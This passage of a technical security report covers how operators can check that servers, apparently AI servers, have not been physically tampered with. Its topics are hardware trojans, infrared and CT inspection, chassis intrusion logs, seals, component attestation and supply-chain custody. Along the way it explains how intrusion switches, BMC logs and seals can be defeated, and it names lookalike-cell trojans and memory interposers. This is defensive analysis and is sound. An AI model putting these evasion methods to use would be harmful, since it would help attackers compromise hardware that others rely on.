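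Better analysis helps up to a point. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same images by comparing the positions of tiny metal connections in each cell, and found all 40 changes. But they also found pairs of cells with opposite functions that look the same. In the 28 nm chip, for example, five pairs had identical connection patterns. Most of these pairs were an inverter, which flips a signal, and a buffer, which passes it on unchanged.

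Dorschel and colleagues designed an attack around these pairs. They swapped two cells in a 28 nm version of a small open-source processor's design, and three in a 65 nm version, so that the check on whether a program may perform a restricted operation always passed. They did not manufacture the chips, but their existing images of the individual cells indicated that an inspector would see nothing wrong. Only a chip's designer can block this attack by leaving the lookalike cells out of sensitive chips, which adds little overhead.

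Even a perfect image of the cells would not reveal every attack, because an attacker can change a transistor's doping (the impurities that determine how it conducts) without changing its shape. Dorschel and colleagues note that special electron-microscope techniques can reveal doping, but they expect these techniques to be costly and difficult to apply to an entire chip.

### Infrared inspection of packaged chips

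Huang's infrared method, IRIS, images a chip intact and on its board, but doesn't capture fine detail. Silicon becomes transparent to infrared light at wavelengths slightly above 1,000 nm, where ordinary camera sensors still have some sensitivity. Huang removed the infrared filter from a digital camera, shone 1,070 nm light at the back of a chip and photographed the reflection from the metal layer closest to the transistors. Each exposure takes several seconds.

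Each pixel in his images covers between 1.1 and 1.9 micrometers. A typical logic gate in a 28 nm chip is about 0.8 micrometers tall, so IRIS cannot show individual gates, and it would miss both the two-cell attack and a change in doping. An inspector can still use it to count the main functional blocks of a chip and, even in chips below 10 nm, to measure a block of memory to within a few rows or columns. This is enough to expose a counterfeit chip or a substantial extra circuit.

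Huang proposes combining IRIS with a self-test. The chip would compute a checksum that depends on its internal state, and an altered chip would need extra circuitry to fake the right answer. Including more state in the checksum makes that circuitry larger, until the camera can detect it. By his rough estimate, a few bits of state would suffice in a 28 nm chip, while newer chips would need more. Designers would have to build the self-test into the chip, so it does not help with processors already in service.

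IRIS also works only where the back of the silicon is exposed. Many server processors sit under a metal lid, which a technician would have to remove and replace without damaging the chip. The method seems better suited to small security chips, where Huang expects it to be most useful. The inspector also needs a reference, but chip makers rarely publish their designs, so Huang suggests building databases of infrared images of genuine chips.

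X-ray ptychography is the main alternative that leaves the chip intact, and it can show the pattern of transistors. It needs a building-sized particle accelerator, and few exist, so an operator would have to send the chip away and trust everyone who handled it on the way back.

### How many boards to inspect

Because CT takes hours per image, an operator may only be able to inspect a sample of boards. Suppose it receives N boards, k of which an attacker has altered, and inspects n chosen at random. Let s be the sensitivity, the probability that the inspection recognizes an altered board it examines.

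Any particular altered board has a chance of n/N of being in the sample, and so a chance of s·n/N of being caught. It escapes with probability 1 − s·n/N. The attacker succeeds completely only if all k boards escape, so the probability of catching at least one is approximately

P ≈ 1 − (1 − s·n/N)^k

Suppose ten of 10,000 boards have been altered, and inspectors check a random sample of 500 using a method that detects 90% of the altered boards it examines. The chance that a given altered board goes undetected is 1 − 0.9 × 500/10,000 = 0.955. The chance that all ten go undetected is 0.955^10, or about 63%, so the chance of detecting at least one is about 37%. If only one board is altered, the chance of detecting it is 4.5%.

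| Boards inspected out of 10,000 | 1 altered | 10 altered | 100 altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4.5% | 37% | 99% |
| 2,000 | 18% | 86% | Over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 90% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Sampling is therefore a reasonable defense against someone who alters boards in bulk and hopes that some reach a valuable customer, but a poor one against an attacker who alters only the specific server they want to compromise. The sample also has to be unpredictable, because a supplier who knows which boards the operator will inspect can leave those unaltered.

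The formula is too optimistic because it treats each altered board as a separate chance to catch the attacker. An attacker will probably use the same implant on all of them, and if the imaging method cannot show that implant, every altered board will pass. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the method always recognizes the implant and a 10% chance that it never does. Inspecting all 10,000 boards then gives a 90% chance of catching the attacker, however many boards the attacker altered, instead of the near certainty in the table. The X-rays of 1978 had a sensitivity of about zero for battery-powered implants, so X-raying more typewriters would not have helped.

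False alarms and scan time limit how many boards an operator can inspect. If the operator inspects all 10,000 boards in a delivery and 1% of the good ones raise an alarm that an expert can't dismiss, it has to tear down about 100 boards to find perhaps one implant. Inspecting a sample of 500 would lead to about five teardowns. At three hours of CT per board, one machine would take about two months to scan the sample and more than three years to scan the full delivery.

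A sensible compromise is to photograph every board, which takes seconds, and reserve CT for a random sample and any board with an unexplained difference. The photographs would reveal crude additions, and an attacker who disguised an addition better would still run some risk of a CT scan.

Even a perfect inspection becomes outdated as soon as somebody else can reach the board, because they could then add a DDRop interposer. Huang calls this a gap between the time of check and the time of use, and it applies to any method that examines hardware away from where it will run. The inspection image remains useful evidence about the server only if the operator can also tell whether anyone has opened the case since it was taken.

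## Chassis switches, seals and management-controller logs

Many servers have a small switch under the lid that registers when someone opens the case, and an operator can put seals across the lid.

### From the lid to the log

A wire connects the switch to the baseboard management controller (BMC). The BMC runs on standby power, so it works even when the main processor is off, as long as the server is plugged in. *Intrusion Detection Guide*, an independent tutorial from April 2026 for the open-source BMC software OpenBMC, describes a complete design.

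When the lid is on, the switch connects one of the BMC's inputs to ground, so the BMC reads a low voltage. Removing the lid breaks that connection, and a resistor pulls the voltage up. A cut or corroded wire has the same effect, so it raises an alarm instead of hiding an opening.

The BMC does not run while the power cable is out, so the design uses a latch to record whether the lid is opened during that time. The latch is a pair of logic gates that flip when the lid opens and stay flipped when it closes. It is powered by a coin cell, and a 220 mAh cell lasts about five years at the target current of under 5 microamps. When power returns, the BMC reads the latch, logs any opening and resets the latch. Someone could open the lid during the reset, which takes about 10 milliseconds, so the BMC reads the latch again before it finishes.

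The circuit is a teaching example that its designers tested only in an emulator. But according to the tutorial, the standard OpenBMC software used in real products handles only the live switch. Manufacturers that use it have to add the latch themselves, or the server will miss any opening while the cable is unplugged.

### What IPMI and Redfish report

The BMC passes the event to the operator's monitoring software through IPMI, an older management standard, or Redfish, its web-based successor. IPMI identifies physical security sensors by the number 05h and the kind of event by a second number, the offset. *Chassis Subsystem*, part of an Intel server board manual, lists offset 00h for chassis intrusion and 04h for "LAN leash lost", which means someone has unplugged a network cable that was present when the BMC started. IPMI also has offsets for the drive bays, the expansion cards and the processor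 area, for manufacturers that fit a separate sensor to each.

Redfish has two properties for intrusion, which its publisher, the industry body DMTF, defines as follows:

| Property | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| IntrusionSensor | Normal | The sensor detects no security condition at present |
| IntrusionSensor | HardwareIntrusion | A door, lock or other barrier is in an insecure state |
| IntrusionSensor | TamperingDetected | The sensor has detected physical tampering |
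| IntrusionSensorReArm | Automatic | The sensor returns to Normal when the condition ends |
| IntrusionSensorReArm | Manual | The sensor keeps its state until a user sets it to Normal |

The re-arm setting determines whether periodic sensor checks reveal a brief opening. Suppose monitoring software reads the sensor every hour, and an attacker opens the case at 2:10 and closes it at 2:16. With automatic re-arm, the sensor reads Normal at both 2:00 and 3:00, and only the event log records the opening. With manual re-arm, the 3:00 reading is HardwareIntrusion. OpenBMC's *intrusionsensor* code uses automatic re-arm unless the manufacturer chooses otherwise.

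Manual re-arm is also weak, because any client with the right permissions can write Normal to the sensor over the network. Intel's copy of the IPMI specification likewise includes a command that lets software set the state of any sensor that supports it. How far a reading of Normal can be trusted therefore depends on the people and programs that could have written it.

### How Dell, HPE and Supermicro record an opening

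Dell's *PowerEdge* troubleshooting guide lists code SEC0031 for a chassis open while the power is on and SEC0033 for one open while the power is off. The sensors also work without AC power. Dell says that if someone opens a server in transit, an entry appears in the log of the server's BMC, which Dell calls iDRAC, after the customer connects the power.

HPE's BMC, called iLO, logs both the opening and the closing of the access panel. HPE (2024), in its *Compute Security Reference Guide*, says that this happens "regardless of the server power state". That certainly covers a server that is switched off but plugged in, and probably an unplugged one too, since HPE enables the switch on servers it ships under its Trusted Supply Chain program. In an advisory about three of its storage servers, HPE adds that closing the cover turns off the amber warning light, but the log entry remains.

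Supermicro's servers differ in how they clear the alert triggered by opening the lid. On one system, the alert persists after the lid is replaced until an administrator resets it through the BMC (Supermicro, 2018). On a newer model, the ARS-110M-NR, the alert is supposed to clear itself when the lid is on. If it does not, Supermicro suggests shutting the server down and removing power for 30 seconds. An attacker fitting an interposer to a memory module has to shut the server down anyway, so on this model they could clear the alert by unplugging the server while they work. A log entry might survive, but only if the BMC had power when the lid came off.

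A buyer who needs evidence of whether a server was opened in transit should therefore test the exact model by unplugging it, opening and closing the chassis, then restarting it and checking the log.

### Ways around the switch

Dell's guide has technicians press the switch by hand and confirm that the error clears. An attacker could hold the switch down with tape, but by the time they can apply it, the BMC or latch has usually registered the opening. It would be more effective to reach the switch before lifting the lid, perhaps with a thin tool through a vent or a gap in the case. The difficulty depends on the server model, and an attacker can buy the same model to practice on.

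An attacker can also tamper with the switch's wires. In the tutorial's circuit, joining the two wires makes the lid appear permanently closed. On at least one Supermicro board, unplugging them seems to be enough. Supermicro told a user who often worked with the lid off to disconnect the switch's connector and clear the alarm, which would then stay off. That board apparently registers a disconnected switch as a closed lid, a fault the tutorial's wiring is meant to avoid.

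An attacker can also avoid triggering the switch by leaving the lid closed. A single switch covers only one panel, and a server has drive bays at the front, expansion slots at the back and often a metal base that someone could cut. Some attacks don't require opening the chassis. *Common Security Threats v1.0* (Edery, King and colleagues, 2020), a threat list for Open Compute Project server designs, includes an attacker who plugs a malicious USB or PCIe device into an existing connector. The switch offers better protection against memory interposers, because the DIMM slots are normally under the lid.

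The coin cell can fail without an attack. Dell servers used to log a warning when the cell fell to about 2.7 volts and a critical event at about 2.6 volts, and the front light turned amber. According to Dell's *PowerEdge* notice on coin-cell batteries, this changed for one generation of servers starting in August 2024 and for two later generations starting in February 2025. The newer firmware removes the battery sensor from every management interface. If the cell is dead, the BMC logs a single informational event when power returns, with a message that intrusion detection may not work while the server is unplugged, and the light stays blue. Dell reasons that for most customers replacing the battery is not worth an outage.

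That is sensible for customers who use the battery only to keep the clock running, but anyone relying on it to detect tampering gets the warning only after the unprotected period has ended. An operator could compensate by treating this event, BAT0022, as a possible chassis opening and inspecting the server.

An attacker who has opened the case can also remove the coin cell to wipe the latch, then put it back. In the tutorial's countermeasure, the BMC generates a new random 16-byte number every 15 minutes while the server is running. It writes the number to a small memory powered by the coin cell and stores a keyed checksum of it elsewhere. Removing the cell while the server is unplugged erases the number, so at the next start the BMC finds that the checksum no longer matches and logs a battery removal. Because the number changes regularly, an old copy is of little use. The attacker can still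 defeat this check by extracting the checksum key, or by connecting a second battery before removing the first.

An attacker with administrator access can clear or turn off intrusion alerts and logging, which is easier than any of these methods. Supermicro (2024) says that resetting the intrusion sensor in the BMC clears the alert and its event log entry. On Supermicro's older X10 boards, an administrator can delete the sensor to stop its alerts. According to HPE's advisory, a firmware setting can turn off intrusion logging, though HPE recommends against using it.

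On some boards, an attacker can turn off intrusion logging without the BMC's password. ASRock Rack's *How to enable/disable the chassis intrusion function by IPMITool?* (2025) shows how to control the logging with a command run from the server's own operating system, which requires only administrator rights. The TEE.fail attack already requires control of that operating system, so on such boards anyone able to carry it out could turn off the logging before opening the chassis.

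### When the attacker controls the BMC

Everything above assumes that the BMC reports its readings accurately. In March 2025, the security company Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in MegaRAC, BMC software that AMI supplies to several server makers. The flaw let an attacker who could reach the BMC over the network bypass its login through the Redfish interface, then control the server remotely, install malicious firmware or damage the machine beyond repair. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10, and in June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers were known to be using.

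Six months after Eclypsium's disclosure, the security company Binarly described two flaws in Supermicro's BMC firmware, CVE-2025-7937 and CVE-2025-6198. An attacker with administrator access to the BMC could use either flaw to install altered firmware that passed the signature check. The first bypassed Supermicro's January 2025 fix for an earlier flaw. According to Binarly, the second also defeated the BMC's root of trust, which is supposed to reject altered firmware when the BMC starts.

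An attacker who uses these flaws to replace the BMC's firmware controls the only record of the chassis being opened. The altered firmware can report a closed lid, discard the latch's reading and show a clean log, and it remains after the server's operating system is reinstalled. Manufacturers have issued patches, but a patch cannot restore trust in records the BMC produced while it was vulnerable.

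### What would make the record trustworthy

The easiest improvement is to copy each event off the server immediately, since an attacker who later takes over the BMC cannot delete a copy stored elsewhere. HPE servers can send intrusion alerts to a remote log server, by email or through SNMP, a common monitoring protocol. Dell's iDRAC can also send alerts for particular log events. But an attacker can block an alert by unplugging the network cable first, or prevent it from being created if they already control the BMC. The monitoring system therefore has to flag servers that stop reporting and check every lost connection against planned work.

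Signed logs protect existing entries, usually by including in each entry a hash of the one before it, so that altering or removing an entry in the middle breaks the chain. An attacker can still delete entries from the end. If the last entry, number 50, records the chassis being opened, deleting it leaves a valid chain of 49. A verifier can detect this only if it has already received entry 50 or knows that more entries should exist. Signing also doesn't prevent false entries if the compromised BMC holds the signing key.

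A separate security chip would deal with this better. The latch would connect directly to the chip, which would have its own battery and a counter that only goes up. The BMC could read the counter but not change it. Suppose the counter stands at 6 when a server enters service, and technicians then open the server twice for repairs. If the counter reads 9, somebody has opened the server once without a record. A counter is more useful than a flag because a flag has to be reset after each repair, which gives an attacker a chance to reset it too.

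The chip could then include the counter in its attestation. The verifier would compare the counter with the maintenance records and send no data or keys if the two disagreed. An attacker could still defeat this check by holding down the switch, but no longer with a stolen BMC password.

Few products come close to this. An ordinary Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP report contains no information about the server's lid. *Attestation of System Components v1.1* (Palmer, Edery and colleagues, 2023) describes the Open Compute Project's design, in which network cards, drives and other devices sign measurements of their own state. Its examples are firmware hashes and boot parameters, which stay the same when someone opens the case. The project's threat list helps explain the omission. It covers tampering with the root-of-trust chip, but handles tampering with the rest of the board by assuming that attackers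 have limited physical access, and it excludes attacks on the board's buses.

HPE offers a partial substitute called Server Configuration Lock. The server stores a fingerprint of its memory modules, processors, expansion cards and firmware, in some models inside a security chip called a TPM. If any of these has changed when the server next starts, it halts until an administrator enters a password. This should catch a replacement module that reports a different identity, but probably not an interposer that passes on the original module's identity. HPE's latest servers also have a secure enclave in iLO 7 that supports FIPS 140-3 Level 3, a US government security standard, although HPE describes its role as managing keys rather than recording intrusions.

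Some other products respond to an opening instead of only logging it. HP's business PCs have an option to clear the TPM, including its keys, after someone removes the cover. IBM sells cryptographic cards that erase their keys when they detect tampering, and Apple activates a tamper switch in its AI servers before shipping them. One older Oracle server shuts down immediately if someone removes the lid while it is running. That would interrupt an attack on a running machine, but it wouldn't stop someone from installing an interposer, because they would already have shut the server down.

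### What seals add

A seal shows tampering without relying on the BMC. FIPS 140-3 applies to cryptographic modules, which are devices or components that protect keys. At Level 2, the module needs either a tamper-evident coating or seal that an attacker must break to reach the keys physically, or pick-resistant locks on its doors and covers. The enclosure must also be opaque, so that nobody can study the parts inside without opening it. Level 3 also requires the module to erase unprotected keys when someone opens a cover.

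A Level 2 certificate covers only a particular module, which may be one card in a data center server whose own lid has no seal. Level 2 also sets no minimum time that a seal must withstand a skilled attacker, and it leaves routine inspection of the seals to the module's owner.

The best-known tests of seals come from the Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, led by Roger Johnston. Defeating a seal means opening it and then closing or replacing it without the usual inspection revealing it. *Vulnerability Assessment of Security Seals* (Johnston and Garcia, 1997) covers 94 kinds of passive and electronic seals, many of them used in important applications. The team learned to defeat all 94 with quick, inexpensive, low-tech methods, and found that a seal's price was a poor guide to its security.

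Johnston later moved to Argonne National Laboratory, and his team's results eventually covered more than 200 kinds of seal. The median time for one practiced person to defeat a seal was under a minute. Installing a memory interposer takes minutes, so a typical seal would add little to the length of an attack.

Seals still have some value despite these results. The testers could practice on spare seals, while a real attacker may have only one chance in a guarded room where colleagues might notice. Johnston and Garcia also concluded that small, cheap changes to a seal or to how people used it could often improve security dramatically. Much depends on the inspector, who must know what a defeated seal of that type looks like and have time to look for it. A technician who glances at a thousand lids during a shift is unlikely to notice a slightly lifted corner.

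Inspectors can detect a seal that has been replaced with another from the same roll if the seals are numbered and they check the number against a record kept elsewhere. A forger can still print the same number on a copy. Random patterns are harder to reproduce, so some people cover a screw with glitter varnish, photograph it, and compare it with a new photograph later. This works for a laptop or a few sensitive servers, but a large data center would need software to compare the images and someone to make a new pattern after each repair.

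Johnston's group proposed a better principle, which it called anti-evidence. An ordinary seal has to preserve a sign of tampering, which an attacker tries to remove or hide. An anti-evidence seal stores a secret when closed and erases it as soon as the seal is opened. The inspector then asks for the secret, which an attacker who opened the seal cannot restore. The random number in the OpenBMC tutorial works in much the same way, except that it is erased by removing the battery rather than by opening the lid. If opening a server erased a key needed for attestation, even a customer who never visited the building could detect the opening.

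### Innocent alarms

Most chassis intrusion alarms are not caused by attacks. Dell warns that the chassis message can be a false positive, and Intel advises staff in its manual to check first for a loose or badly fitted switch. According to Nutanix's *Chassis Intrusion Feature* (2021), an intrusion event typically occurs when a technician opens the machine to replace a part. Lenovo's *A056F0200* page lists the event as informational, with no automatic notification to the support team.

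Suppose an operator has 50,000 servers and opens each one for repair once every two years on average. That makes 25,000 openings a year. If wrong serial numbers or late paperwork prevent the operator from matching 1% of them to a repair ticket, it has 250 unexplained openings a year. A malicious opening would be one more item on that list, and the staff investigating it might assume it was another clerical error.

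People get used to clearing such alarms. HPE's advisory recommends marking the event as repaired after opening the cover, which changes it from yellow to green in the log. Supermicro advised the user with the noisy alarm to disconnect the sensor. According to Netgate's *Re-arm the Chassis Intrusion Switch*, the fans in the company's 8300 appliance run faster until administrators reset the switch, which gives them another reason to do so promptly. These practices are reasonable in an ordinary data center, but an attacker could rely on staff to clear or disable the alarm.

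An operator can reduce false alarms by filing a ticket before each repair. Software then accepts any opening that matches a ticket's server and time, and sends the rest to a person. HPE's separate entries for opening and closing also show how long the job took. These checks would catch a stranger who opened a server with no ticket, or a technician who opened the wrong one. They would not catch a technician who added an interposer while replacing a faulty fan, because the few extra minutes would look like an ordinary delay, such as a stiff screw. To catch that, someone other than the technician has to inspect the memory slots before the lid goes back on.

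Nutanix presents its reset procedure as a safeguard because an intruder cannot reset the sensor without an administrator's credentials. That requirement is a reasonable defense against outsiders or junior technicians, but not against the operator, which issues the credentials, writes the repair tickets and buys the seals.

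## Tracking hardware from factory to rack, repair and disposal

Seals and lid sensors can reveal that somebody opened a server, but they don't identify the parts inside. To identify the parts, an operator needs a record of what left the factory and everyone who has held the machine since. Manufacturers now sign some of these records, and some components can prove their identity with their own cryptographic keys. These checks work well for finding missing or substituted parts, but they do little against an added part that reports no identity or an owner who sets out to deceive an inspector.

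### What the factory records

A server might have two processors, 16 memory modules, four drives and eight accelerators (GPUs or similar chips that run AI models). During assembly, the factory records each part's serial number under the server's serial number, along with the part's public key if it has one.

The customer needs a way to tell that this list is genuine and describes this particular machine. The usual format is the platform certificate, a signed list of components that can include each part's manufacturer, model and serial number. The certificate also identifies a root of trust inside the machine, usually the TPM security chip. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM, last updated the format in January 2026.

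The TPM ties the list to the machine. The company that makes the TPM gives it a unique private key, called the endorsement key, and issues a certificate for the matching public key. The platform certificate refers to that certificate, so a customer can check a new server in three steps:

1. Check the signature on the platform certificate and trace it to the server manufacturer's root certificate.
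2. Encrypt a secret with the TPM's public key. Only the right TPM can decrypt it, so a certificate copied to another server fails here.
3. Read the serial numbers of the parts now in the server and compare them with the list.

In *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (SP 1800-34), Diamond, Grayson and colleagues (2022) tried out three server vendors' versions of this check for NIST, the US standards agency.

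| Scheme, as of 2022 | Where the customer finds the signed record | What ties it to the server |
|---|---|---|
| Intel Transparent Supply Chain | On Intel's web portal, under the server's serial number | The TPM |
| Dell Secured Component Verification | In the server's BMC | A private key in the BMC, plus the serial number of the TPM's certificate |
| HPE Trusted Supply Chain | In secure storage on the server | The TPM, plus an identity key that cannot leave it |

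Dell's tool first checks the signature and challenges the BMC to prove that it holds the right key. If either check fails, the tool stops before it looks at any parts. Otherwise, it lists every part it expected and every part it found. It works without a network connection, so a customer can run it before connecting the server to a network. Intel's record also includes batch and lot numbers, which could help a customer find affected servers if a batch of parts later turned out to be bad.

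### Components with their own keys

A serial number is data that a part reports about itself, and it can be easy to copy. A memory module, for example, keeps its serial number on the small chip whose contents the BadRAM attack changed. A private key inside a chip is much harder to copy, and some accelerators, network cards and drives now have one.

DMTF's *SPDM Specification* defines a common way to use these keys. In February 2026 it became part of an international standard, ISO/IEC's *Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026). The maker gives the device a key pair, and usually a certificate, during or after manufacture. The device can then sign a random challenge to prove its identity, and sign measurements such as hashes of its firmware. This works like processor attestation, except that the request often comes from another component of the same server.

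Some devices derive a second key partly from their firmware, so that different firmware produces a different key. These devices certify the second key with their permanent key.

A device can comply with SPDM without doing any of this. The mandatory messages only let the two sides agree on a version, capabilities and algorithms. Certificates, challenges and measurements are all optional, so a buyer has to ask which requests a device supports. NVIDIA (2025) lists all three for its network devices. DMTF also leaves key generation to the manufacturer. It strongly recommends giving each device a unique key generated from strong random numbers, but a customer cannot easily check whether the manufacturer followed this advice or kept copies of the keys.

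SPDM also can't rule out an interposer between an accelerator and its slot, because the interposer can pass the challenge and the signature along unchanged. The host and accelerator can set up an encrypted session, which would stop the interposer from reading or altering their traffic. But ordinary memory modules, where the 2025 and 2026 attacks took place, have no key for setting up such a session.

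### Sealed and tracked in transit

The factory closes the box with numbered tape or a seal, and the carrier may put a numbered bolt through the doors of the truck or container. The manufacturer should send the seal numbers and the parts list to the operator separately from the shipment, so that a thief with access to the box can't change the paperwork to match. At each handover, the two sides record the time and check that the seals are intact.

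A location tracker adds a record of the route, and the operator can ask about any unexplained stop. But the tracker records only its own position, so someone could take the server out of its box and leave the tracker behind.

There seem to be no public figures on how often custody fails at each stage. The best-documented failures happened between the factory and the data center, while shipping companies or resellers held the hardware. They were either interceptions, in which somebody altered the server and sent it on to its buyer, or diversions, in which the server went somewhere else.

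The US National Security Agency (NSA) carried out the best-known interceptions. In May 2014, the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an internal NSA document from June 2010 that Edward Snowden had taken. It described how the agency intercepted servers and routers on their way to its targets and redirected them to a secret location. Staff there installed beacons, which would later contact the agency over the network, then repackaged the equipment and put it back in transit. In one case, a beacon made contact several months later, and the NSA used it to explore the network the device was on.

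A photograph published with the document showed staff opening a Cisco box. There is no public evidence that Cisco knew about the interception, and the company protested to President Obama. In 2015, Cisco said it was shipping equipment for some sensitive customers to unrelated addresses so that an interceptor would not know which boxes to open. This is a sensible defense against someone who relies on shipping labels, but it does not stop someone who can read Cisco's orders.

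The document doesn't specify whether the beacons were extra chips or altered firmware. Checking serial numbers against a list would probably have missed both. An agency with a workshop and time to practice would probably have had little trouble getting past seals.

More recently, US authorities hid location trackers in selected shipments of AI servers that they thought were at high risk of diversion to China, according to an August 2025 Reuters report cited in The Nation Thailand's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025). Some trackers were the size of a smartphone and others were much smaller, according to Fortune's *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (2025). Most seem to have been in the packaging, but Crouse's *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (2025) reports that some were inside servers from Dell and Supermicro.

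Five people in the server supply chain knew about location trackers in AI chip shipments but not who had installed them or where along the route, according to Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*. The manufacturers may have cooperated, in which case whoever had custody of the servers knew the trackers were being installed. Otherwise, someone opened the servers in transit and could have used the same access to fit an interposer.

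### Arrival and admission

When the server reaches the data center, staff compare the seals with the numbers they received. They then connect the power, read the BMC's log for any opening in transit, and run the vendor's check of the parts. Diamond and colleagues recommend doing this on a quarantine network, which isolates the new machine until it passes, and they also started each server from their own software over the network instead of trusting the software already on its drives.

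The server itself reports much of the data about its components. Some of this data comes from a table that the server's firmware fills in, and altered firmware could copy the expected values into it. An operator should therefore verify the firmware before relying on the parts list.

If everything matches, the operator adds the server to its inventory under a unique identifier and signs the keys that let it into service. (Apple has an outside observer monitor this step for its AI servers.)

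US federal agencies also have to follow NIST's catalog of security controls, SP 800-53. SR-9 requires a program to protect equipment against tampering, and SR-11 requires procedures to detect counterfeit parts and keep them out. SR-10 requires agencies to inspect equipment for tampering at random, at set intervals or when something looks wrong. Each agency decides which components to inspect and how often, so it can comply with SR-10 by opening every server or very few. NIST's standard baselines require SR-9 only for systems where a breach would do the most harm.

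### What the NIST demonstration detected

Diamond and colleagues worked with laptops from several makers, servers from Dell, HPE and Intel, and three Seagate drives. They checked each machine on arrival and kept monitoring some of them in use. Each drive used its own keys to sign a challenge, to show that it was a genuine Seagate product, and then to sign hashes of its firmware. The team compared these hashes with values from Seagate.

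The team then produced some failures on purpose:

- They gave Intel's tool the parts record of a different machine, and later the wrong platform certificate. The tool rejected both.
- They simulated a swapped component by changing the virtual hardware of a virtual machine. The monitoring software reported it.
- They took the cover off an HP laptop. The laptop disabled itself until an administrator unlocked it.

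These results show that the tools detect when a machine doesn't match its record. They are weak evidence of how well the tools would work against attackers, because nobody in these tests tried to make a false record match a machine. Diamond and colleagues say that the work was not a red-team exercise, in which testers play the attacker. They also left out any protection that a customer can't verify electronically, such as a seal. One of the main tools was an NSA prototype that the agency did not intend for production use.

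The clearest gap is an added part with no identity. Suppose someone fits a memory interposer in slot 7. The tool can still read the serial number of the module in that slot through the interposer, so it finds all 16 memory modules on the list and reports a perfect match. The table below compares this with other changes.

| Change to the server | Comparing serial numbers | Challenging the parts' keys |
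|---|---|---|
| A missing part, or a replacement with its own serial number | Found | Found, if the original had a key |
| A replacement with a copied serial number | Missed | Found, if the original had a key |
| A genuine part with altered firmware | Usually missed | Found, if the part measures that firmware and signs the result |
| An added interposer that passes everything on | Missed | Missed |
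| An empty replica with real labels | Found once someone tries to switch it on | Found once someone tries to switch it on |

An operator can find an interposer by looking at the slot or comparing an image of the board with a reference image. Electronic inventory checks include neither step, so a server can pass every test in the NIST demonstration and still contain an interposer.

### Spare parts and repairs

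Repairs probably give an insider more opportunities to tamper with a server than shipping does. A server ships from the factory once, but technicians may open it several times over its life, and each time they have a reason to install a new part.

Suppose the memory module in slot 7 fails after a year. A technician takes a spare from the storeroom, and the record should show who took it, which server it went into and what happened to the old module. Before the server goes back into service, the operator repeats the arrival check, which should find exactly one difference, the new serial number in slot 7. Any other difference would mean something else had changed. If the check finds no difference, either the technician did not replace the module or the new one has a copied serial number.

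Somebody then has to update the signed list, or the server will fail every later check. The Trusted Computing Group defines a delta certificate for this purpose, which records a change made since the original certificate. Each delta certificate refers back to the original, so a verifier can follow the server's history of repairs. Any organization can issue one, and the verifier decides which issuers to accept. Diamond and colleagues note that the issuer is generally the server's owner.

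That is reasonable for an operator checking its own machines, as long as the person who signs is not the technician who did the repair. It is less helpful to an outside inspector, who after a few years of repairs may have only the owner's word for much of the memory and many of the accelerators.

Dell's own technicians, by contrast, collect the new list of parts with special tools, and Dell signs it with the same authority that signed the original. An owner would then need Dell's signature to hide a swapped part that reports its identity correctly.

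Spare parts need their own custody records. A spare may sit on a shelf for months, where fewer people are likely to watch it than a running server. An attacker who alters a spare usually can't choose which server it will go into, but that may not matter if compromising any server in the building is enough. Modules salvaged from retired servers are even riskier because the factory's records list them as part of another machine.

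Because accelerators are expensive, operators often return faulty ones to the vendor. A returned accelerator still contains its key, so the operator should stop accepting that key when the accelerator leaves the building. The vendor may need to turn on debugging functions to find the fault. DMTF warns that a device should not be trusted in any debug mode that might expose its keys or let someone modify its firmware.

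If the same accelerator comes back from repair, its original key may still work, even though someone has had physical access to it for weeks. The operator should treat it as a new delivery and inspect it again. An enhancement to SR-11 in SP 800-53 similarly requires agencies to keep parts under configuration control while they await repair or return to service.

### Drives and retired servers

Drives need stricter treatment than other parts because they keep their data without power. NIST's guidelines on erasing storage, SP 800-88, define three levels of erasure. Clearing overwrites the data with ordinary commands. Purging makes recovery infeasible even in a laboratory. Destruction, for example by shredding or melting, makes recovery equally infeasible and leaves the drive unusable.

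Clearing is a poor choice for solid-state drives because they keep spare areas that ordinary commands can't reach. Erasing the key that encrypts a drive purges it in seconds, but only if the drive encrypted everything from the start and nobody has copied the key.

Reliable destruction also depends on tracking each drive until it is shredded. Staff can scan each drive when they remove it, when they put it in a locked bin and when they feed it to the shredder. If they removed 40 drives and shredded 39, they have to find the missing one. They should take the same care with other chips that keep data without power, including those that hold the BMC's firmware and settings.

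Dell's certificate and the keys behind it can identify a server for its whole life, even after the operator retires it. The operator therefore has to remove the server from its own list on the day the server leaves.

### Dummy servers and moved labels

The most detailed public account of people defeating custody checks on AI servers comes from a US criminal case. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people linked to Supermicro with conspiring to divert servers containing NVIDIA accelerators to China without the required licenses. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, claiming to be their end user. Prosecutors allege that it had a logistics firm repack many of them in unmarked boxes and send them to China.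 At least $510 million worth of servers allegedly went to China this way in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

One of the three, a contractor named Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Supermicro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the third defendant has not appeared in court (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Supermicro is not a defendant. The details below come from the indictment and remain allegations against the other two men.

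Supermicro's compliance staff became suspicious as the orders grew, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). The defendants allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that the buyer had enough data center space for everything it had ordered.

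They also allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of dummy servers, non-working replicas of the real ones. Supermicro's auditors visited one of these warehouses in August 2025. In December, before an inspection by the US Department of Commerce, Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked some of the same dummies. They used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial number stickers and attach them to the dummies and their boxes, then repacked the dummies. Surveillance cameras in the warehouse recorded them.

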